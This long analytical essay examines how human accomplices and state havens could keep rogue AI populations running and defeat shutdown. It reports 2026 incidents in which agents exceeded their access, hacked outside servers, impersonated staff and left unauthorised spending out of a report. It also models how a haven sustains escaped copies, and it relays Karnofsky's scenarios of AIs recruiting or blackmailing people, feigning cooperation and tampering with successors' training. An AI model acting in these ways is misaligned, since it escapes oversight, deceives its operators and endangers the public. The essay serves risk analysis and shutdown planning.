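# Human accomplices and state havens for rogue AI populations

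## What an escaped AI would need from people

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps running and acting without authorization from its developer or any lawful operator. A rogue AI population consists of many running copies of one or more such systems, whether or not the copies coordinate. By late 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that either existed. However, several AI companies had disclosed that their agents (models that pursue a goal with tools such as a web browser or a command line) had broken into other organizations' computers.

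An escaped system would still depend on things that people own, operate and pay for. Some people might supply them on purpose, for profit, conviction or national advantage, and others without knowing it. Their help would affect how hard the system is to shut down and whether it could go beyond surviving to gain power over people. Research on loss of control has tended not to cover such helpers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places loss of control among malfunctions and treats malicious use by people separately. An escaped system with a willing host would belong in both categories. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) covers only cases that no human intended.

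### What keeps a model running

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, which engineers call inference. A copied model can act only while chips are running it, with electricity and a network connection. Somebody has to pay for these, or be charged for them without noticing.

Persistence means continuing to run despite efforts to shut the system down. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to obtain computing resources, copy oneself to new machines and adjust to shutdown attempts, all without human help. A system fully capable of this could persist without accomplices. A weaker system might also persist if people did what it could not, so human help could matter well before any system is fully autonomous.

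Besides chips, power and a network, the system would need money, a legal identity and physical labour. Tests provide a little evidence about money. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, reported that an OpenAI research agent spent test money without permission and left the spending out of its report. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent noted unauthorized attempts at cryptocurrency mining in December 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Spending test money does not show that a system could earn enough to rent a data centre.

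The need for a legal identity is harder to get around. AI systems are not legal persons, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. A rogue AI would therefore need a person or a company to sign a lease, pass a bank's identity check or register a business. It would also need someone to replace failed hardware.

| Need | Criminal group | Sympathizer | State |
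|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hijacked servers, or servers rented under false names | A home computer, an employer's cloud account | National or requisitioned data centres |
| Electricity | The supply at a rented site | A household or office supply | Priority on the grid, its own power stations |
| Network | Disguised or resold connections | An ordinary internet line | Control of the country's own links |
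| Money | Proceeds of crime, laundering services | Savings, donations | A public budget |
| Legal identity | Front companies, forged papers | Their own name and signature | Genuine papers and licences |
| Physical labour | Hired technicians and couriers | Spare time | Permanent staff and guards |

A protector is any person, group or state that hosts, funds or shields a rogue AI. An accomplice is a protector that is a private person or group, and an unwitting accomplice is one that does not know what it is helping. States differ from accomplices in scale and because they command the police who would otherwise carry out a shutdown. A haven is a place where a rogue AI can run because whoever controls the territory will not or cannot shut it down.

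### Five kinds of help

Help can be knowing, paid, coerced, deceived or merely negligent, and the difference matters mainly for what it would take to end it.

Knowing helpers understand what the system is and want it to keep running, so telling them the truth changes nothing, and the authorities have to arrest them, buy them off or act without their cooperation. Paid helpers act for the fee. Someone who resells server space, for example, may suspect what a customer is and not ask, but will probably stop once the money runs out or the legal risk outweighs it. Coerced helpers act under threat, such as the threat of exposure, and so have a reason to defect as soon as someone can protect them. Deceived helpers believe they are working for an ordinary client, and may well shut the system down when an investigator tells them what it is. Negligent people help without acting on the system's behalf,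 by leaving a password in public view or a server unwatched.

The kinds shade into one another. An employee whom the system deceived in March may find out in June and stay for the salary.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technology risks, described two of these routes in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). A system could pay a cloud provider for computing, or it could run on hardware that someone else pays for, without the owner's knowledge. Either way, he argued, there would be no one to turn it off. That seems too strong, because the provider could turn it off once warned, even though the developer could not. Paid and unwitting hosts give the system time until it is discovered. After that, the outcome depends on whether the host still refuses to act once informed.

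### Uncontainable, and capable of disempowering humanity

An AI is uncontainable when humans can no longer reliably shut it down without consequences they would find unacceptable. It is capable of disempowering humanity when it could take lasting control of human affairs despite resistance, which is much harder than avoiding shutdown.

An AI system could be uncontainable and still be far from able to rule people. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that small models might within months be able to copy themselves across poorly secured household devices, with no central switch to stop them, as The Straits Times reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," two of its researchers wrote, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* (2026). If one did exist,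 as many thousands of small, slow models in cheap television boxes, nobody would persuade every owner to throw the box away. The population could well be uncontainable, but it would be unlikely to be able to rule anyone.

Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and colleagues that sorts losses of control by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). Low severity with low persistence is "deviation", high severity with low persistence is "bounded" loss of control, and high severity with high persistence is "strict" loss of control. The scheme has no name for low severity with high persistence, which is where the television boxes would fall.

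The definition of uncontainable depends heavily on the words "at a cost they would accept". A phone call is enough to get a model removed from a careless company's server. Removing the same model from a government's data centre might require sanctions or a military strike. A protector can therefore make a system uncontainable without changing the system itself. Shelter alone does not bring a system to the higher threshold, which requires the ability to win a contest with the rest of the world.

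Definitions of "loss of control" also vary. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel defined it as the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to the Hindustan Times. Uuk and colleagues set the threshold earlier, where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 under the earlier threshold, but it is less clear whether it did under the panel's definition, because OpenAI was able to stop them.

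### The incidents of 2026

The July case is the most serious that any company has disclosed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and looked for answers elsewhere, mainly at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and no human directed it. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a research cluster inside OpenAI.

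OpenAI's security staff noticed odd activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the test. By 23 July the company had shut down the known workloads of the research model's family and locked away the weights. It found one more version of the model still in light use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the machines and met no human resistance, but the final shutdown still came nine days after it stopped the test.

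An earlier clean-up did not last. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, which erased a message board the agents had improvised there. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind. This is the closest thing to persistence disclosed in 2026, but the activity returned because OpenAI started agents again on its own systems. OpenAI's summary of what the agents obtained includes credentials, data and server access, but no copy of their own weights.

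Other developers had cases too. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. It later disclosed a fourth incident. One model deleted a real company's records, and another published a malicious software package that real machines installed. According to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026), Anthropic said that none of the models in the first three incidents had tried to copy itself out, and that it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Google's Gemini got into systems at three companies in May, and a Meta model altered another company's internal systems. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced their cases to test environments mistakenly left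 connected to the internet.

Some cases arose outside hacking tests. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government. In October, about 40 agents run by the research firm Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, after the firm gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

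No account of these incidents describes a human protector, or a model that kept running after its operator shut it down. People helped only through negligence. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed online, and a customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application accessible without a login. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it.

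The agents rarely approached people. One of the July agents proposed emailing a dataset's owner a single polite request for access, but another agent vetoed it. Epoch AI staff opened a hotline for the agents and received 487 messages in three hours, and some agents posed as the organization's employees, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has recorded more deliberate attempts to manipulate a person.

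The absence of a protector is less reassuring because the disclosures have gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that reviewed the July events, to look only at 7 to 13 July. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations and was still working through roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked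 Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and some of the alleged losses of control may not have involved break-ins.

People may also wrongly blame an AI for ordinary failures. When outages struck Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary raised the possibility that a superintelligence was responsible. Investigators traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a capacity problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

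### Careless security and the difficulty of reversal

Some specialists think "rogue" is the wrong word. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training rewarded, inside sandboxes with "extremely lax" security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the July breach negligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have long doubted that capable models must escape control, concede that companies neglected basic safeguards more than the two researchers had expected. According to The Indian Express, they still see no loss of control, because the agents were working on assigned tasks and humans could intervene.

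OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company had not applied its usual safeguards to the test, and it later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for customers. But OpenAI blames the training as well as the security, because the training had reinforced elaborate cheating.

Even if a lax sandbox fully explains how an agent got out, as the sceptics argue, whether anyone can get it back depends on where the weights are, who owns the chips and what that owner wants. In July, OpenAI had the weights, owned the chips and wanted the agents stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that humans could intervene, but that was due as much to this arrangement as to the agents themselves. An agent with no ambitions of its own that pursues an assigned task without limit, on the servers of a host who profits from it, is as hard to switch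 off as one that schemes.

Forecasts differ on how soon this could matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that this was unlikely any time soon. He could imagine things getting out of hand if a model kept reappearing after each shutdown in a place its pursuers could not reach, such as Russia. He called that unrealistic because the best current models need massive data centres, and few places in the world could host them. His objection applies to an escaped model that has to find its own hardware, and is much weaker if the owner of a suitable data centre decides to run the model there.

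## The theoretical case that one protected site can defeat a shutdown

If the owner of a single data centre chose to run an escaped model, the rest of the world could still shut down every copy it found elsewhere. In theory, those shutdowns might achieve little, because one surviving file of weights is enough to restart the population.

If responders wipe 9,999 of 10,000 copies of a model, the remaining copy is still a complete model and can do whatever the others could once it has chips to run on. If each copy then produces a new one every ten days on average and nobody interferes, the population would return to 10,000 in about 92 days.

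The surviving copy does not have to be running. Weights on an unplugged drive use no power and send no traffic, so a search for active systems would miss them. The key material that OpenAI's agents left behind in July 2026 posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

### A model of one haven

A simple model shows how a haven could prevent a shutdown that would otherwise succeed from ever being completed. The model's numbers are invented for illustration, since there is no known rogue population to measure.

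Call the copies that run outside the haven "exposed", and let E be their number. Exposed copies multiply at a rate g per day, and responders remove them at a rate k per day. Responders are winning outside, so k is greater than g. The haven holds K copies that responders cannot touch, and each of these places new copies outside at a rate m per day. The number of exposed copies then changes as follows:

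dE/dt = (g − k)E + mK

The term (g − k)E is negative and shrinks the exposed population, while mK is the steady supply from the haven. The two cancel out when

E = mK / (k − g)

If g = 0.10, k = 0.30, m = 0.01 and K = 10,000, an exposed copy lasts a little over three days on average. Exposed copies make only one new copy for every three that responders remove, so without the haven they would die out. But the haven supplies 100 new copies a day, so the exposed population settles at 100 / (0.30 − 0.10), or 500. At that level, responders remove 150 copies a day, while exposed copies make 50 and the haven supplies the other 100. Responders would remove about 55,000 copies a year without eliminating the exposed population.

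Without the haven, the same effort succeeds quickly. A population of 10,000 exposed copies falls below one in about 46 days.

| Day | Exposed copies without a haven | Exposed copies with a haven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,353 | 1,786 |
| 20 | 183 | 674 |
| 30 | 25 | 524 |
| 46 | 1 | 501 |
| 60 | Fewer than 1 | 500 |

For about the first ten days, responders watching the count would have trouble telling the two cases apart and might think they were winning in both. The plateau at 500 copies that follows would suggest a hidden source, and responders who knew g and k could calculate that it supplies 100 copies a day.

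The 46-day figure is an average. If the rates are probabilities that apply to each copy independently, there is about a 50% chance that at least one copy is still running on day 46, and about a 4% chance on day 60.

Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, a preprint by an independent researcher, had already found the same pattern in a model that uses generations instead of days. In that model, a steady inflow holds an otherwise declining population at a positive level, and without the inflow the population dies out.

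The haven matters most for systems that would be eliminated without it. If k were smaller than g, the exposed copies would multiply anyway and the haven would only speed them up. If the model cannot copy itself outside at all, so that g is zero, and people in the haven do all the placing, the exposed population still settles at about 333. A protector could therefore sustain a population that cannot replicate by itself.

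The model also assumes that responders keep removing copies at the same rate indefinitely. Removing 150 copies a day costs money, and a government might cut the budget after a quiet year. If k fell from 0.30 to 0.15, the exposed population would rise from 500 to 2,000.

### Closing the haven or sealing it

If the authorities close the haven while 500 copies are exposed, the supply stops and the exposed population falls below one in about 31 days. If the closure were badly planned and all 10,000 protected copies escaped to unprotected machines just before the raid, responders would face 10,500 exposed copies and would still need only about 46 days. This assumes that they could remove copies at the same rate from a much larger population and that no copy found another haven, since a single new haven would start the process again.

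Responders could instead leave the haven alone and stop copies from getting out, which lowers m in the equation. Cutting m to a tenth of its value cuts the exposed population from 500 to 50. Achieving the same result through faster removal would mean raising k from 0.30 to 2.1, or catching a typical copy in about 11 hours instead of three days. However, containment has to be very thorough to eliminate the exposed population altogether. If one copy gets out every five days, there is still an average of one exposed copy at any time.

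Perfectly sealing the haven would still leave 10,000 copies running inside. It would stop copies from moving, but any that kept an internet connection could still break into computers or hire people remotely. Responders would also have to restrict the haven's traffic, and no single company or agency controls enough of the network to do that. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists replicating agent populations among its concerns. It similarly argues that once agents operate on the open internet, the means of control pass from the organization that deployed them to shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

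### When removing most copies might be enough

So far the copies have multiplied independently. If they depend on each other, partial success at shutdown could count for a great deal.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled a population of agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents there. In each round the group makes one joint attempt, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents, N. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one. Whether or not the attempt succeeds, the group loses a fraction μ of its members to detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets. The population grows only if κp(N) exceeds μ. Because larger groups succeed more often, there is a critical size below which a group fails too often to replace its losses and dies out. Above that size, it keeps growing. Ecologists call this a strong Allee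 effect and have described it in animals that need company to survive.

In one of their examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to break even. If each increase in numbers brings a small benefit, the critical size is about 463. Responders who cut such a population from 10,000 to 400 could in principle stop there and let it disappear.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. They built it to help companies decide how many agents they can safely deploy together, so applying it to shutdown planning is an extrapolation. They do not claim to know the threshold for present systems, and they note that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of no more than 16 agents. They also expect the threshold to fall as individual agents become more capable.

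A haven would weaken even this reason for optimism. If exposed copies can exchange discoveries with the 10,000 inside, the group working together stays far above 463 no matter how many exposed copies responders remove. The threshold could help responders only after they cut communication between the haven and the outside.

### Many small hosts

A protector does not have to be large. Suppose that twenty small hosts each hold a copy, and that the authorities have a 95% chance of closing any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of closing all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one host survives. To have a 95% chance of closing them all, the authorities would need about a 99.7% chance of closing each one.

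The assumption that the closures are independent is doubtful, and dependence between them could raise or lower the chance of closing every host. The hosts might rent from the same reseller or use the same payment service, so that one arrest exposes the rest. If the authorities close one host and seize a customer list that raises their chance of closing each of the others to 99%, their chance of closing all twenty becomes about 78%. But the first raid might warn the others instead. If it lowers the chance of closing each of them to 90%, the chance of closing all twenty is only about 13%. Legal differences could also lower the chance, since a raid in one country may prompt hosts to move to another that does not cooperate.

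Knowing that each host closes 95% of the time therefore isn't enough to predict whether the whole shutdown will succeed. If all twenty hosts always close or survive together, the shutdown succeeds 95% of the time. If exactly one host always survives, and it is equally likely to be any of the twenty, each host still closes 95% of the time but the shutdown never succeeds. Planners would learn more from finding out what the hosts share than from a better estimate of how often a single raid works.

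### Why nobody can prove deletion

Inspectors can watch a host switch off its machines, but they cannot confirm by watching that it has kept no copy of the weights. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying ordinary data is undetectable, so a server cannot prove that it did not keep a secret backup.

Cryptographers have looked for ways to prove that data has been deleted. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) describes a scheme that encodes data in quantum states, which in general nobody can copy, so that a recipient can prove it has given up any chance of reading the message. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026), in the same line of work, also starts from the premise that such a proof is impossible for ordinary data. This work does not help with a model whose weights have already existed as an ordinary file.

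*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions one limited exception to the rule that deletion of ordinary data can't be proved. Roughly, a verifier who knows how much memory a device has can make the device fill all of it with other data, leaving no room for the original. That might work for a small sensor, but the owner of a data centre can copy the weights to another drive before the test begins.

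In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the problem to advanced AI. He examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The plan he considers would ban training above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let states inspect each other. It focuses on training because that is easier to police than running a model. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but someone with the weights can run it on only a few.

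The plan becomes much harder to carry out once somebody has trained a model that Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous. By this he means a model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, that could substantially help to develop one that would, or that somebody could modify to do either. Deleting it would not settle the matter, because the state that deleted it could not prove to others that no copy remained. Barnett gives several reasons:

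- The weights of the leading open models come to around one terabyte, which is easy to copy.
- Training itself spreads copies over many chips and saves the model repeatedly along the way.
- Even with tamper-proof records of the training, somebody might extract the weights through a hardware side channel, that is, by picking up information that a chip leaks as it works.
- The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief.

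Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion of weights is an unsolved problem.

He has rival governments in mind, but the argument applies equally to a government that sheltered a rogue AI and later regretted it. Even if that government deleted every copy, it could not prove that it had. Other states would have to monitor chips instead of files, which is also Barnett's answer for any dangerous model that exists. He thinks this could be prohibitively difficult because the monitoring would have to cover even small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies the same gap in a different setting. Inspectors must check both that a state's declarations are correct and that it has no undeclared large clusters.

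Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. He rates the release of models capable of autonomous replication and adaptation as almost impossible to reverse, and states' refusal of international verification as reversible. These two ratings seem right. Nobody can recall a released model after an unknown number of people have copied it. A government that refuses verification can change its policy or lose office, and Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

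A temporary refusal can still have permanent results. Barnett marks refusal of verification as a possible direct cause of the development of catastrophically dangerous models, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. If a state sheltered a rogue AI for two years and then expelled it, copies of the weights might already have reached other hosts. The haven model doesn't capture this because it counts only running copies, and files may remain in storage after those reach zero. Closing a haven early is therefore much better than closing it late, even though in the model the running copies reach zero about 31 days after closure in either case.

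The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. He does not attach probabilities to them or derive them from past cases. He also notes that some systems able to replicate and adapt might spread widely while being far from capable of large-scale harm. For a catastrophically dangerous system, he cites a report by the research organization RAND that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and says even these might fail.

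Other papers, some with overlapping authors, agree about the weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett wrote with two colleagues, says it is very challenging to prevent the use of powerful weights once malicious actors or the public have them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty proposal his plan is based on, accepts that it is not feasible to stop people from using openly released models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly.

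These statements mostly concern models that anyone can download, but a haven might closely guard its only copy. Barnett says that if only a limited group had the weights, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that they had succeeded.

### How protectors fail

The haven model's least realistic assumption is that K never changes. A haven's chips and electricity limit how many copies it can run, and its operators may quarrel, run out of money or go to prison. If a haven has a 1% chance of closing each day, it has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. The 500 exposed copies would then survive only if the system found new protectors about as fast as it lost old ones.

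The arithmetic of the twenty hosts also works against protectors. Imagine a secret haven with a staff of 50, each of whom has a 2% chance of informing on it in a given year. If they decide independently, the secret has only about a 36% chance of lasting the year. A reward or a promise of immunity would make informing more likely, above all among helpers who acted only for money or under threat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI, and notes strong precedent for them. The staff's decisions are probably not independent, however, and a close-knit group of believers may keep a secret that 50 hired technicians would not.

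A fixed site is also easier to find than scattered copies. Barnett suggests looking for undeclared facilities through satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and records of chip purchases. If a haven holds 10,000 of a population's 10,500 copies, a single successful operation there could stop 95% of the population. The operators could keep the site small to avoid notice, but a site with 100 copies, placing new ones at the same rate per copy, would maintain only five outside.

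A government that shelters the system openly has less need for secrecy. Outsiders might know where the building is and still be unable to enter it without the host's consent. Whether they could force access depends on what they are willing to risk in confronting that state. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of states that refuse to cooperate. He is less hopeful if those states hold many untracked chips.

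Developers could also make models less useful to anyone who steals them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes models that run only on specific hardware, so that a leaked copy would be hard to use elsewhere. This might stop twenty small hosts with ordinary equipment from running the model. It would be less effective against a state that could obtain the hardware, and it would not affect weights that had already leaked without this restriction.

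Finally, a surviving population may not matter much. If it were sealed inside one building, unable to send out copies or act through the network, it would have escaped shutdown without threatening anyone beyond its host. Holden Karnofsky's argument that AIs with a secure base could go on to defeat humanity requires them to build up strength there, which a weak or isolated system might never do. Other states might reasonably decide to watch such a site indefinitely rather than risk a war over it. They would need to know what the copies were doing, because Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous includes systems that can substantially help develop harmful successors. Leaving the copies alone would be much riskier if they had the skill and enough chips for that kind of research.

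## Arguments and scenarios on the path from survival to power

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and joined Anthropic in 2025, argued in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AIs with a protected base could build up enough strength there to defeat humanity. Other writers have since published scenarios, invented stories with dates and figures, in which criminals, cults, cloud companies and governments help AI systems. Readers can use these arguments and stories to identify which steps a path to power would need and where people could interrupt it, but not to estimate how likely any of it is.

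### The "AI headquarters"

Karnofsky assumes that people have built AI systems with human-like abilities to research and plan, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside whether AIs would want to do this. He does not assume superintelligence, meaning abilities vastly beyond those of humans, because he thinks AIs could succeed through numbers alone.

His figures draw on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need. He supposes that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for 10^16 seconds in total, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

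If it became obvious that such a population was hostile, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of its servers are. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. His main route to one has five steps, each resting on a premise that needs separate support.

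1. AIs recruit people. They offer valuable inventions or instructions for making money, or they deceive, blackmail or threaten. They may also promise, sincerely, to treat their helpers better once AIs are in charge. The premise is that recruits will keep helping for months or years, and one successful trick does not establish that.
2. The recruits rent servers and buy property in their own names. On paper everything belongs to humans, so the authorities have trouble noticing the danger. The premise is that purchases large enough to matter can pass as ordinary business.
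3. The headquarters earns money, buys more chips and land, and does research. The premise is that the copies earn more than they cost to run, and that sellers keep supplying them.
4. It develops weapons and gathers allies until governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The premise is that designs become working weapons before anyone decides to act.
5. AIs elsewhere join in. People shut down the ones they catch but lose the use of many of their own servers and robots, and the headquarters outgrows them. The premise is that AIs built by different companies will side with each other against their owners.

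Karnofsky also describes shortcuts. AIs might threaten a political leader or the head of a company, or stay on a company's servers and pretend to do useful work. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they might defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government for its help. A deal would replace the second step and much of the fourth, since a government already has land and an army. But Karnofsky mentions this idea only briefly, and does not explain why the government would agree or what would stop it from cheating.

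Karnofsky's second version of the scenario is set in a world that has deliberately created few AIs. There, one AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies and start earning money. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe this world, because anyone who could rent enough computing power could quickly create a great many AIs.

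The first two steps are about survival, and the last three are about power. Karnofsky writes that a fairly modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of AIs. By his figures, a site with a thousandth of the original training capacity could run about 300,000 copies. But if the AIs on the other 99.9% of the capacity stayed loyal to people, those copies would face about 300 million equally skilled opponents. Karnofsky also says the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. The argument therefore depends most on the fifth step, which a haven does little to secure.

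### Objections, and Karnofsky's later views

One published critic of the essay, who claims no specialist knowledge, finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that numbers alone would cause it. A manager suddenly given a million new staff would have to work out jobs, teams and a chain of command before using them. Inventions also take time to make money. Inventors have to find components, test prototypes and often win a regulator's approval, and a new drug can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market.

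This objection weakens the third step more than the fourth. A headquarters under suspicion would have particular trouble finding suppliers and customers, but building an illegal weapon doesn't require a regulator's approval. Financial trading and software also make money much faster than drugs do.

The critic also complains that the essay neglects rivalry between states. If the United States and China each came to see advanced AI as decisive, they would probably fund it themselves and put it in guarded sites with their own power supplies and protection against missiles and hackers. Such sites would be closed to outsiders long before any AI inside them misbehaved. If the AIs then turned against their overseers, they would already have a headquarters without having bribed or deceived anyone to get it. A facility that protects an AI from spies could be hard to distinguish from one that shields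 it from oversight.

This account of how an AI headquarters might arise seems better than Karnofsky's. It replaces his first two premises, about recruits and disguised purchases, with something governments already do for nuclear weapons research.

Karnofsky returned to the subject in July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin asked whether a superintelligent AI would find takeover easy or hard, and Karnofsky's answer depended on how many AIs took part. He thought people would be in great trouble if almost all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons. He guessed that many of the obstacles would lie in coordination between AIs at different companies. He also observed that a side with 90% of the resources has usually won, and suggested that responsible companies could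 use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

Karnofsky now thought that the best strategy for an AI of roughly human ability might be to behave perfectly and wait, because people would hand it more and more of their work and make it more powerful on their own initiative. Wiblin pointed out that a patient model might be replaced by a successor with different goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could create a deadline. An AI facing one might tamper with the training of its successors, or look for a safe space, a "little power centre" where it could make plans and strike deals with other AIs.

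In the 2022 version, the headquarters was a base for industry and weapons, but in this version it is mainly a place to negotiate from. An AI that openly flees to a haven gives up the trust and access it would have gained by waiting. Escape would therefore appeal most to an AI that expects to be replaced soon, and less to one whose influence is growing. An AI could also combine the two strategies, with some copies fleeing while others stay at work and deny any connection.

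Karnofsky suggested that AIs could also protect themselves politically. They might befriend people, complain credibly of unfair treatment, and build a movement whose members would be angry if anyone interfered with the AIs. He did not claim much certainty about any of this, telling Wiblin that "everyone's just making stuff up here."

### What a host can give and what it can withhold

An AI system needs a place to run a few copies to survive, but it would need much more to gain power. The most useful protector is one that can supply things that are hard to buy.

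Chips are the clearest example of what a rogue AI could gain from human accomplices or a state haven. To develop a stronger successor, it would need the large clusters used for training, and it would probably run many failed experiments first. A cooperating laboratory would let it test materials or pathogens that it could otherwise study only in simulation. With a factory, it could build its designs without ordering parts from companies that might ask what they are for.

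A state can also give a rogue AI population more legal cover than an individual accomplice can. An accomplice can sign a lease or register a company, but a judge can order the police to search the premises. A state can license the work, issue genuine papers to the people involved and refuse requests from foreign courts.

The biggest difference between states and other accomplices is deterrence. A criminal group can hide an AI but cannot deter an army from coming after it. In Karnofsky's argument, the AI has to build its own deterrent, which takes time and risks discovery. A nuclear-armed host would provide one from the first day. However, the weapons would still belong to the host and would protect the AI only as long as the host's leaders were willing to risk a war over it.

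The system depends on its host in the same way for everything else on the list. A host can ration chips and electricity, and give more of them to copies that do what it wants. It can inspect the system's work and cut its connection to the outside world. It can also give the system's location or weights to a rival government in return for money or an end to sanctions.

The ability to copy a rogue AI may be its host's greatest advantage, and one the host would not have over a human guest. A host that holds the weights can run a copy on a disconnected machine, try an offer on it in a thousand different wordings, and learn how it responds before dealing with the copies that matter. If one version becomes uncooperative, the host can go back to an earlier one.

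These controls are weaker than they look. A host that cuts the network connection also loses whatever the AI was earning or stealing for it. Nobody can read everything that 10,000 copies write, so inspectors would need AI to help them, and the best AI available might be the model they were inspecting. An AI with copies elsewhere has less reason to fear losing the host's copies. A capable model might also recognise a test and give misleading answers.

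Some invented figures show how a host could misjudge its position. Suppose the AI brings in v = $2 billion a year and has a probability p of seizing control of the host in any given year. Suppose also that the host would put its loss in that case at L = $100 billion. Sheltering the AI is worthwhile in a given year if

v > pL

which holds as long as p is below 2%. A government that believes p is 1% expects to come out $1 billion ahead each year. If p is really 5%, it is losing $3 billion a year on average. Its accounts would show a steady profit until the takeover happened.

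L also covers only the host country's losses, not the rest of the world's. A ruler may use an even smaller L. A ruler who personally keeps the income and fears a coup more than a rogue AI could rationally accept a risk that would be terrible for the country and much worse for the world.

### Who would end up in control

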